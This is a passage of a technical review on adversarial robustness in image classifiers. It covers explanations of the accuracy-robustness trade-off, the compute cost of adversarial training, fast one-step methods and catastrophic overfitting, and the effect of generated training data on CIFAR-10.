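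In both tasks, the classifier with the lowest natural error has the highest boundary error. But Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, object that in both tasks the attacker can change the best possible classifier's answer. The usual attack budgets for images are meant to be too small to allow this.

Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for this mechanism in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels that correlated very weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. A classifier given standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was also robust, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

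### Are real classes too close together?

A trade-off is unavoidable if pictures of different classes are so similar that an attacker can turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is the case by finding, for each picture, the nearest picture of a different class in the training set, using the ℓ∞ distance. The table shows the smallest distances in each dataset. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

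| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After Yang and colleagues removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, all the distances were greater than twice the budget. The Restricted ImageNet budget is about a third of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but the distances are also greater than twice 4/255.

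Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the perturbation budget is at most r. The classifier measures the distance from the input to every class and picks the nearest. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from all others. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the picture is still at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. A tie is possible only if the perturbation has size exactly r. They concluded from this theorem and their measurements that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

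The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. The proof relies on the distance to every possible picture of a class, but the datasets contain only a sample of those pictures, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In high dimensions, even a large sample from overlapping classes can look well separated. In the artificial task above, two examples with opposite labels almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, while twice the budget is only 0.16. A dataset drawn from that task would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on it.

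The measurements rule out the simpler explanation that the benchmark datasets contain many near-identical pictures with different labels. They do not rule out that an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that, even if such a classifier exists, networks may reach their high accuracy by relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

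### A flaw in the training objective

Another explanation is that adversarial training requires predictions to be more stable than the data justify. Suppose 80% of people would call a blurry picture x a cat, and 70% would say the same of a slightly altered version x′. The ideal classifier would give probabilities for cat of 80% and 70%. But adversarial training compares the prediction at x′ with the label at x, so it penalizes the classifier for correctly predicting 70% at x′.

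Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, made this argument precise. Let p(y|x) be the true class probabilities and q(y|x) the classifier's. The usual objective minimises

E [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x), q(y|x′) ) ]

where x′ ranges over the pictures within the budget. The true probabilities themselves generally don't minimise this quantity, so a perfect classifier would count as imperfectly robust. Pang and colleagues replaced the label at x with the label at x′:

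E [ max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′), q(y|x′) ) ]

Self-consistent robust error (SCORE) is zero when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for every input, so under this measure accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

The difficulty is that nobody knows p(y|x′) for real pictures. Pang and colleagues got around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance measure, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. If R is the old error and S is the new one, both measured with such a distance, then

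|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

where C is the average, over all pictures, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. While R is large, lowering it also tends to lower S. Once R falls below C, lowering it further forces S up again, because the classifier has become smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional simulation with C at about 0.12, S did begin to rise at roughly that point.

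Plain distances worked badly in practice, so Pang and colleagues trained with the squared error, which has a similar bound. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 trained with TRADES, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 61.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for an earlier method.

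The second comparison probably overstates the effect of the new loss. With squared error already in use, lowering the TRADES weight β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6% and barely changed robust accuracy, so much of the gain may come from the lower β. The improved network's clean accuracy is also still 7.4 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses as the standard baseline for this architecture, so a flawed objective seems to explain only a modest part of the gap.

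Pang and colleagues changed the training objective but not the test. They assume that the most likely class stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, in which case both definitions give the same robust accuracy. Without this assumption, definitions of robustness can give different results. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes classifying every nearby point correctly from classifying the central point correctly and giving every nearby point the same label. Classifying every point correctly is harder when the true labels are uncertain.

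### Too little data

Pang and colleagues concede that a trade-off can persist under their definition when training data are limited. Limited data seem to be a large part of the problem on CIFAR-10, judging by the training and test accuracies that Yang and colleagues recorded.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy on training pictures | Clean accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 100.0% | 93.8% |
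| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial training | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES, β = 6 | 93.3% | 88.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classifies almost all of its training pictures correctly. Nearly all of the 10-point drop in accuracy appears only on new pictures, so the network generalises worse. On Restricted ImageNet, about half of the drop from adversarial training already appears on the training pictures, as does almost all of the drop from TRADES. A shortage of data therefore explains the drop on CIFAR-10 better than the drop on Restricted ImageNet.

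Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require many more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In their task, each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class are scattered around a mean vector θ, and those of the other class around −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each number has a much larger standard deviation, proportional to d^(1/4).

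A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a clean test example the noise largely cancels across the d features, while the small contributions of θ add up to a score of about d. An attacker can prevent the cancellation by shifting every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by roughly ε · d · d^(1/4), which is more than d unless ε is tiny.

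Averaging n training examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attack fails once n is larger than about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any method has a robust error close to 50%, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The value of √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture. These figures show how the requirement grows with picture size, but we can't use them to calculate how many pictures a real network would need, because the theorem contains unspecified constants.

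The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small perturbations. MNIST pictures are almost entirely black and white, which may be why adversarial training has so little effect on accuracy there. At a budget of 0.1, Tsipras and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier had a clean accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for the standard one.

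Schmidt and colleagues' result explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues addressed that question with a task in which the best classifier is also robust. The input is a single number x, and the correct output is x rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers. The rest are perturbed inputs, which lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as that number.

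The correct function is a staircase, but on whole numbers it matches a straight line. Standard training on a few examples finds the line, which predicts the unseen whole numbers well. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around each training example. With 40 examples, it produces an irregular staircase that fits those examples but is wrong at many whole numbers in between. With 25,000 examples, the examples cover every step, and adversarial training has lower error than standard training.

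The loss function in this task is convex, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution, and the extra error comes entirely from the shortage of data. When Raghunathan and colleagues changed the task so that the correct function was a flat line, adversarial training helped at every sample size, because the stable solution was also the simple one. This suggests that robustness lowers clean accuracy when stable functions are more complicated than unstable ones.

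*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by the same group, extended the argument to linear regression. It showed that adding perturbed examples can raise the ordinary error even when their labels are exactly right and the best linear function is perfectly robust. For example, suppose that the true output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and that the features are independent with mean zero. x₁ and x₂ have variance 1, and x₃ has variance 0.01. Training picks the smallest weights (in the ℓ2 norm) that fit the data.

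| Training data | Learned weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) → 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1, 0) → 2 and (2, 1, −1) → 2 | 2/3, 4/3, 2/3 | 0.22 |

The second example is a perturbed copy of the first, with the correct output. Fitting it requires some weight on x₃, and the smallest change to the weights that provides this also moves the weights on x₁ and x₂ away from their true values. Since x₁ and x₂ vary much more than x₃, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.22. One more example in a new direction would determine all three weights exactly and remove this increase in error.

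If poor generalisation is the problem, ordinary remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The standard network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so dropout removed about half of the gap between the two networks. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under attack by almost 4 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

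### Non-robust features

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), proposed that natural pictures contain similar patterns, which they called non-robust features. These patterns help classify new pictures correctly, but people hardly notice them and small perturbations can reverse them. A standard network learns any pattern that lowers its loss. Adversarial training makes non-robust features useless, so the network loses the accuracy they would have provided.

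Their main evidence came from training a network on deliberately mislabelled pictures, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. For example, one can perturb a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and then label it "cat". To a person, it still looks like a dog. Yet a new network trained on such pictures learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly. It must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in pictures of real cats.

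This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain useful information. It doesn't show how much of a standard network's accuracy depends on that information, and therefore how much accuracy a robust network must lose.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis attribute the problem to the way networks store features. In their account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. A layer with n activations can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference if most of the features are absent from any given picture.

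An attacker can exploit overlap between features. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with each of 80 other features by 0.05. If an attacker raises each of those features by 0.1, each one raises the "cat" feature by only 0.005, but together they raise it by 0.4. The same addition of small effects makes linear classifiers vulnerable, but here it can happen again at every layer.

To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them, varying how often the features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about half as large in the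 robust networks as in the non-robust ones.

Superposition can't be measured directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. Their errors should be larger when superposition is greater. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the errors were smaller for more robust networks. PGD attacks also activated about 351 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean images.

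The evidence is weaker for real networks than for small ones. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed. Their autoencoder result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a robust network that has stopped using non-robust features would have fewer features to reconstruct.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ in what they predict about closing the gap.

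| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Inherent trade-off | The gap remains with unlimited data and any network, unless the budget is smaller. |
| Separated classes | The gap can close completely with better training methods. |
| Flawed objective | A better loss narrows the gap, and with enough data it closes. |
| Too little data | The gap shrinks as training data increase. |
| Non-robust features | The gap remains as long as these features carry information that robust features lack. |
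| Superposition | The gap remains in a network of fixed size but should shrink in larger ones, which need less overlap. |

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A standard network may use non-robust features because robust ones take more data to learn, and some useful features may be easy to attack because they overlap with others. The flawed objective that Pang and colleagues describe could add to the accuracy lost from any of these causes. The separation of classes is also compatible with a shortage of data, since a good classifier can exist even when there are too few images to find it.

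The main disagreement is over whether the accuracy gap would remain with unlimited data. It never closes in the task Tsipras and colleagues used, but it disappears in the one Raghunathan and colleagues used. Both groups also trained networks on subsets of real datasets, and their results differed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it once there were enough. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the subset grew. They found no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST at any subset size, and attributed the difference from the earlier result to a better starting point for training. Neither group used more data than the original training sets contained, so the claim that more data would eliminate the gap on CIFAR-10 is an extrapolation.

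## How much extra compute does adversarial training need?

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes eight or nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training. On small datasets, the best one-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD's robust accuracy with less than half the compute, but some of them are unstable. Training the most robust CIFAR-10 networks takes hundreds of times as much compute as ordinary training of the same networks, mainly because their developers use far more images.

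### The cost of one training step

The forward pass, which runs one picture through the network once, is a convenient unit of compute. Ordinary training follows it with a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute because it calculates two sets of derivatives at each layer, one with respect to the layer's inputs and one with respect to its weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about as much compute per picture as 3 forward passes.

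A PGD step takes less compute because the attack holds the weights fixed and needs only the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Its backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass, so the whole step takes about as much as two forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues used these figures to calculate the compute for TRADES with ten PGD steps.

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
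|---|---|
| Prediction on the clean picture, needed by the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps at 2 each | 20 |
| Predictions on the clean and perturbed pictures, needed by the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both predictions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the cost of ordinary training. Reusing the first clean prediction in the loss would save one pass.

Plain PGD training computes its loss only on perturbed images. With K attack steps, each update takes 2K units of compute for the attack and 3 for an ordinary update on the perturbed image, or (2K + 3)/3 times the compute of ordinary training.

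| PGD steps (K) | Cost in forward passes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 |

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler estimate of K + 1, which assumes that each attack step takes as much compute as a full training step. The paper's measured times on CIFAR-100 fall between the two estimates. Training with two PGD steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 from the forward-pass count and 3 from the simpler rule. With seven steps it took 6.4 times as long, compared with 5.7 and 8.

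### Other costs

A project's total compute is the product of four factors: the compute per forward pass, the number of passes per picture, the number of pictures processed, and the number of training runs. The multiplier covers only one of these, but robust training tends to raise all four.

The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained processed 500 million images during training, equivalent to 10,000 epochs (passes through the CIFAR-10 training set). An ordinary schedule of 200 epochs processes 10 million. The longer schedule multiplies the compute by 50 and the attack multiplies it by 9, so training takes about 450 times the compute of ordinary training. A smaller network would need less compute for each pass, and the networks in the study ranged from 6 million to 316 million weights.

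Searching for good settings adds more compute. The study used 238 training runs and over 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that the best network alone took 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is roughly 940 hours on one H100 chip at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the speed Bartoldson and colleagues use in their own estimates. Training rarely runs that fast, so the true figure is probably higher.

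Most research uses much less compute. The table also includes results from two papers on faster training, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) and *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026).

| Training run | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, WideResNet | 13 hours | Shafahi and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD, same network | 90 hours | Shafahi and colleagues |
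| CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD, faster schedule | 1.1 hours | Wong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 2.0 GPU-hours | Pan and Yao |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 500 million pictures | 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOPs | Habibi and colleagues |
| ImageNet, "free" training | 2 days on 4 P100 GPUs, about 190 GPU-hours | Shafahi and colleagues |
| ImageNet, "fast" training, ε = 2/255 | 12 hours | Wong and colleagues |

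The hardware differs, so the hours are only roughly comparable. Before 2019, most groups could not run adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues mention two earlier projects, one of which used 53 P100 GPUs and the other 128 V100 GPUs. Later developers reduced the compute needed by starting from a standard pretrained model or, for AdvXL, by training in two stages, as later sections describe.

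### "Free" adversarial training

PGD training throws away much of what it computes. Each attack step runs a backward pass through the whole network but uses only the input gradient. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this waste by using every backward pass twice:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of pictures and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
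3. Update the weights.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the input gradient, and cut it off at the budget.
5. Repeat these steps m times on the same batch, then use the final δ as the starting point for the next batch.

The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the number of weight updates constant. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25, and each batch appears eight times in a row. The total compute is almost the same as for ordinary training.

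Unlike in PGD, the weights change after every step of the attack, so each input gradient comes from a slightly older version of the network. This seems to do little harm on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
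| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training takes a seventh of the time of 7-step PGD training and produces a slightly more robust model, but clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Larger values of m lower clean accuracy further, partly because repeating batches hurts training even without an attack. Researchers still use free training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

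### "Fast" adversarial training

Wong and colleagues objected that free training is cheap only compared with slow ordinary training. Competitions had already cut the time for training a standard CIFAR-10 network to minutes, while free training still took over ten hours. They returned to the one-step attack from 2014, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak, and changed its starting point:

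1. Draw a random perturbation for each pixel value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at that point.
3. Take one step of size α along its sign, and cut the result off at the budget.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed picture.

By the count above, each training step takes as much compute as 5 forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary step. Wong and colleagues round this ratio up to 2.

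They also borrowed two tricks from fast standard training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for six runs, all using both tricks, under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
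| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A shorter version of the one-step run reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Wong and colleagues compare this with the 80 hours that Mądry and colleagues needed for a similar result. Most of the saving comes from the faster schedule, which also cut PGD training from about 83 hours to 69 minutes (although the networks differed). With the same speedups, PGD is 4.6 points more robust than the best one-step run and takes five to six times as long. These results, from Wong and colleagues' own table, don't fully support their conclusion that one-step training is as effective as PGD training.

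### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs in the table ended with no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. The failure does not show up in the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the original one-step attack and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. From then on, the training attack was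 harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so even that test did not reveal the collapse.

This happens because a one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at one point, then steps to the edge of the budget as if the loss kept rising at the same rate. Training can lower the loss at the end of that step without lowering it elsewhere. If the loss surface curves enough, the one-step attack produces a harmless picture even though damaging ones remain nearby.

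*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) used this idea to explain why a random start helps. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the straight-line assumption is more accurate over shorter distances. This explanation fits the failure with a step of 16/255 in the table above, because a step that long always pushes every pixel value to the edge of the budget. It also suggests that a random start should fail at larger budgets, as it did in the paper's experiments. At ε = 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

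Pan attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. Many training recipes keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's experiment the averaged network kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. After the collapse, moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Because the loss changes so little along this line, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back. These measurements are better evidence for why the network doesn't recover than for why it starts to drift, and Pan's mathematical argument for the drift is informal.

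*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a third account, which compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to treat as a trigger. On this view, the network learns to recognise the attack's pattern instead of the contents of the picture. The three accounts are compatible because one describes the loss surface, another the weights and the third the learned patterns.

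### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, but the resulting model is less accurate. With early stopping, Wong and colleagues' one-step run without a random start reached only 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% accuracy under PGD. One-step training also avoided collapse with a smaller step of 4/255 in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023). In its review of earlier work, *SORA* (2026) describes other methods that add more random noise, adapt the step size or penalize unstable predictions and gradients.

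Some methods choose a better starting point for the attack. The method in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from perturbations found earlier in training. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each picture's perturbation starts from the one found for it in the previous epoch. This spreads a multi-step attack over many epochs, but it requires storing a perturbation for every picture.

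Pan and Yao compared these methods under the same conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs without extra data, repeated each run three times, and kept the version of each network with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images. Keeping the best version is a form of early stopping, which is why plain one-step training scores well above zero here.

| Method | Main idea | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds |
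|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | One step, no random start | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | One step, random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free | Reused gradients | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | Larger random noise | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | Penalty if nearby input gradients disagree | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier perturbations | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% | 2,647 |
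| LIET | Removal of label information | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | Penalty if clean and attacked predictions differ | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | Multi-step attack | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD with much less compute. But the one-step methods all used averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row. No one-step method in the benchmark beats it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, LIET leads by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Still, for many purposes, cutting training time by about 60% is worth losing half a point of robustness.

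The remedies have drawbacks. GradAlign takes almost as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD. NuAT, the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, has 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, while PGD with averaged weights reaches 26.90%.

The PGD attack is also a poor test of these methods. LIET leads PGD training by 1.8 points under the 50-step attack but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. Another method, ELLE, averages 47.19% under 50-step PGD. Under AutoAttack it averages 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. If so, the network that scored near 3% under AutoAttack still scored about 37% under PGD.

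Pan's own remedy uses the averaged weights as a backup. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, it replaces the current weights with the average. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks reached 50.45% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights, and training took 1.05 hours instead of about 2. On CIFAR-100, they reached 27.15%, slightly more than PGD training.

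Without the resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. At that rate a developer would need two attempts on average for each usable network, which would cancel the saving. With the resets, none of four collapsed, but Pan notes that with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. One network also lost its robustness on test pictures while its accuracy under PGD on the held-out pictures stayed high, so the check would have missed it. Resetting did not fix plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan didn't design a special attack against the method, but the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-18, the kind of model AutoAttack suits best.

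### Training without an attack

Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), a method from Habibi and colleagues, trains without attacks. The units of its network are vectors, and over several rounds each one rotates in response to the image and to neighbouring vectors. If a perturbation disturbs a few vectors, their neighbours are meant to pull them back. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, and is then trained on labels in the usual way.

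On CIFAR-10, the arrow network has 86.81% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255, which would be higher than the leading figure on RobustBench. Robust accuracy was 0.17% for a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining and 64.98% for the arrow network without pretraining, so most of the effect comes from the network's design. The effect is also fragile, since letting the arrows turn in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%.

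The robust accuracy comes from a version of AutoAttack for networks with random behaviour, since the arrows start in random positions. It uses two gradient-based attacks instead of the usual four attacks and averages each gradient over 20 random starts. Habibi and colleagues also checked whether the gradients were misleading. Accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, and the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. Both results would be expected if the gradients were useful.

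A third check, however, indicates that the AutoAttack figure overstates OPL's robustness. Perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-50 reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below that figure. An attacker who can see the whole network should do better than one who attacks a different network, so the gradient-based attacks missed many damaging perturbations. OPL's true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower it further. They have not reported an attack designed around the turning arrows. They trained a version without random starts, which the standard four-part AutoAttack could test, but they give only its score under the two-part version.

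OPL took 3.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues took 358 times as many, but it is one of the most compute-intensive CIFAR-10 classifiers ever trained. Training a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD for 100 epochs takes only around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, though the result is much less robust than OPL appears to be. Habibi and colleagues have tested OPL only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so its training compute and robustness on ImageNet-sized images are unknown.

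## Do more data and larger models close the gap?

More data and larger models have narrowed the accuracy gap without closing it. On CIFAR-10, a robust network from 2025 correctly classifies 95.76% of unaltered pictures, about as many as an ordinary WideResNet, and 74.97% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the largest adversarially trained network reaches 83.9% on unaltered pictures, about 7 points below the best standard classifier, and 71.0% under attack. A formula fitted to CIFAR-10 results predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Part of the remaining error comes from attacks that change what a picture shows.

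### Robust overfitting

When a network trains adversarially on a small dataset, its accuracy on attacked test images usually peaks partway through training and then falls, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also happens with multi-step attacks. The problem is much milder in ordinary training on the same data, where clean test accuracy tends to level off instead of falling.

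This is probably because adversarial training must fit a whole region around each training picture. Once the network has learned the patterns that many pictures share, it can lower the loss further only by memorising individual pictures, and a stable region around a memorised picture doesn't help the network classify new ones.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, as with catastrophic overfitting. This limits the damage, but training longer brings no benefit once the peak has passed. More training images address the cause, because a network can't easily memorise images it sees only once or twice.

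### Why generated images help

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so developers generate more with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. The best comparison on RobustBench uses the WideResNet-70-16, a large network that several groups have trained with different amounts of generated data. Robust accuracy here means the lowest known accuracy under attack for each model.

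| Additional training pictures | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also changed between these rows, so the pictures don't account for all of the improvement. Still, the last network was trained on half as many generated pictures as the one before it, and its clean and robust accuracy were both 4.5 points higher, which suggests that the quality of the pictures matters at least as much as the quantity.

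Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network and overfits small datasets easily. Wu and colleagues trained the same ViT for the same number of steps and varied only the share of generated pictures.

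| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
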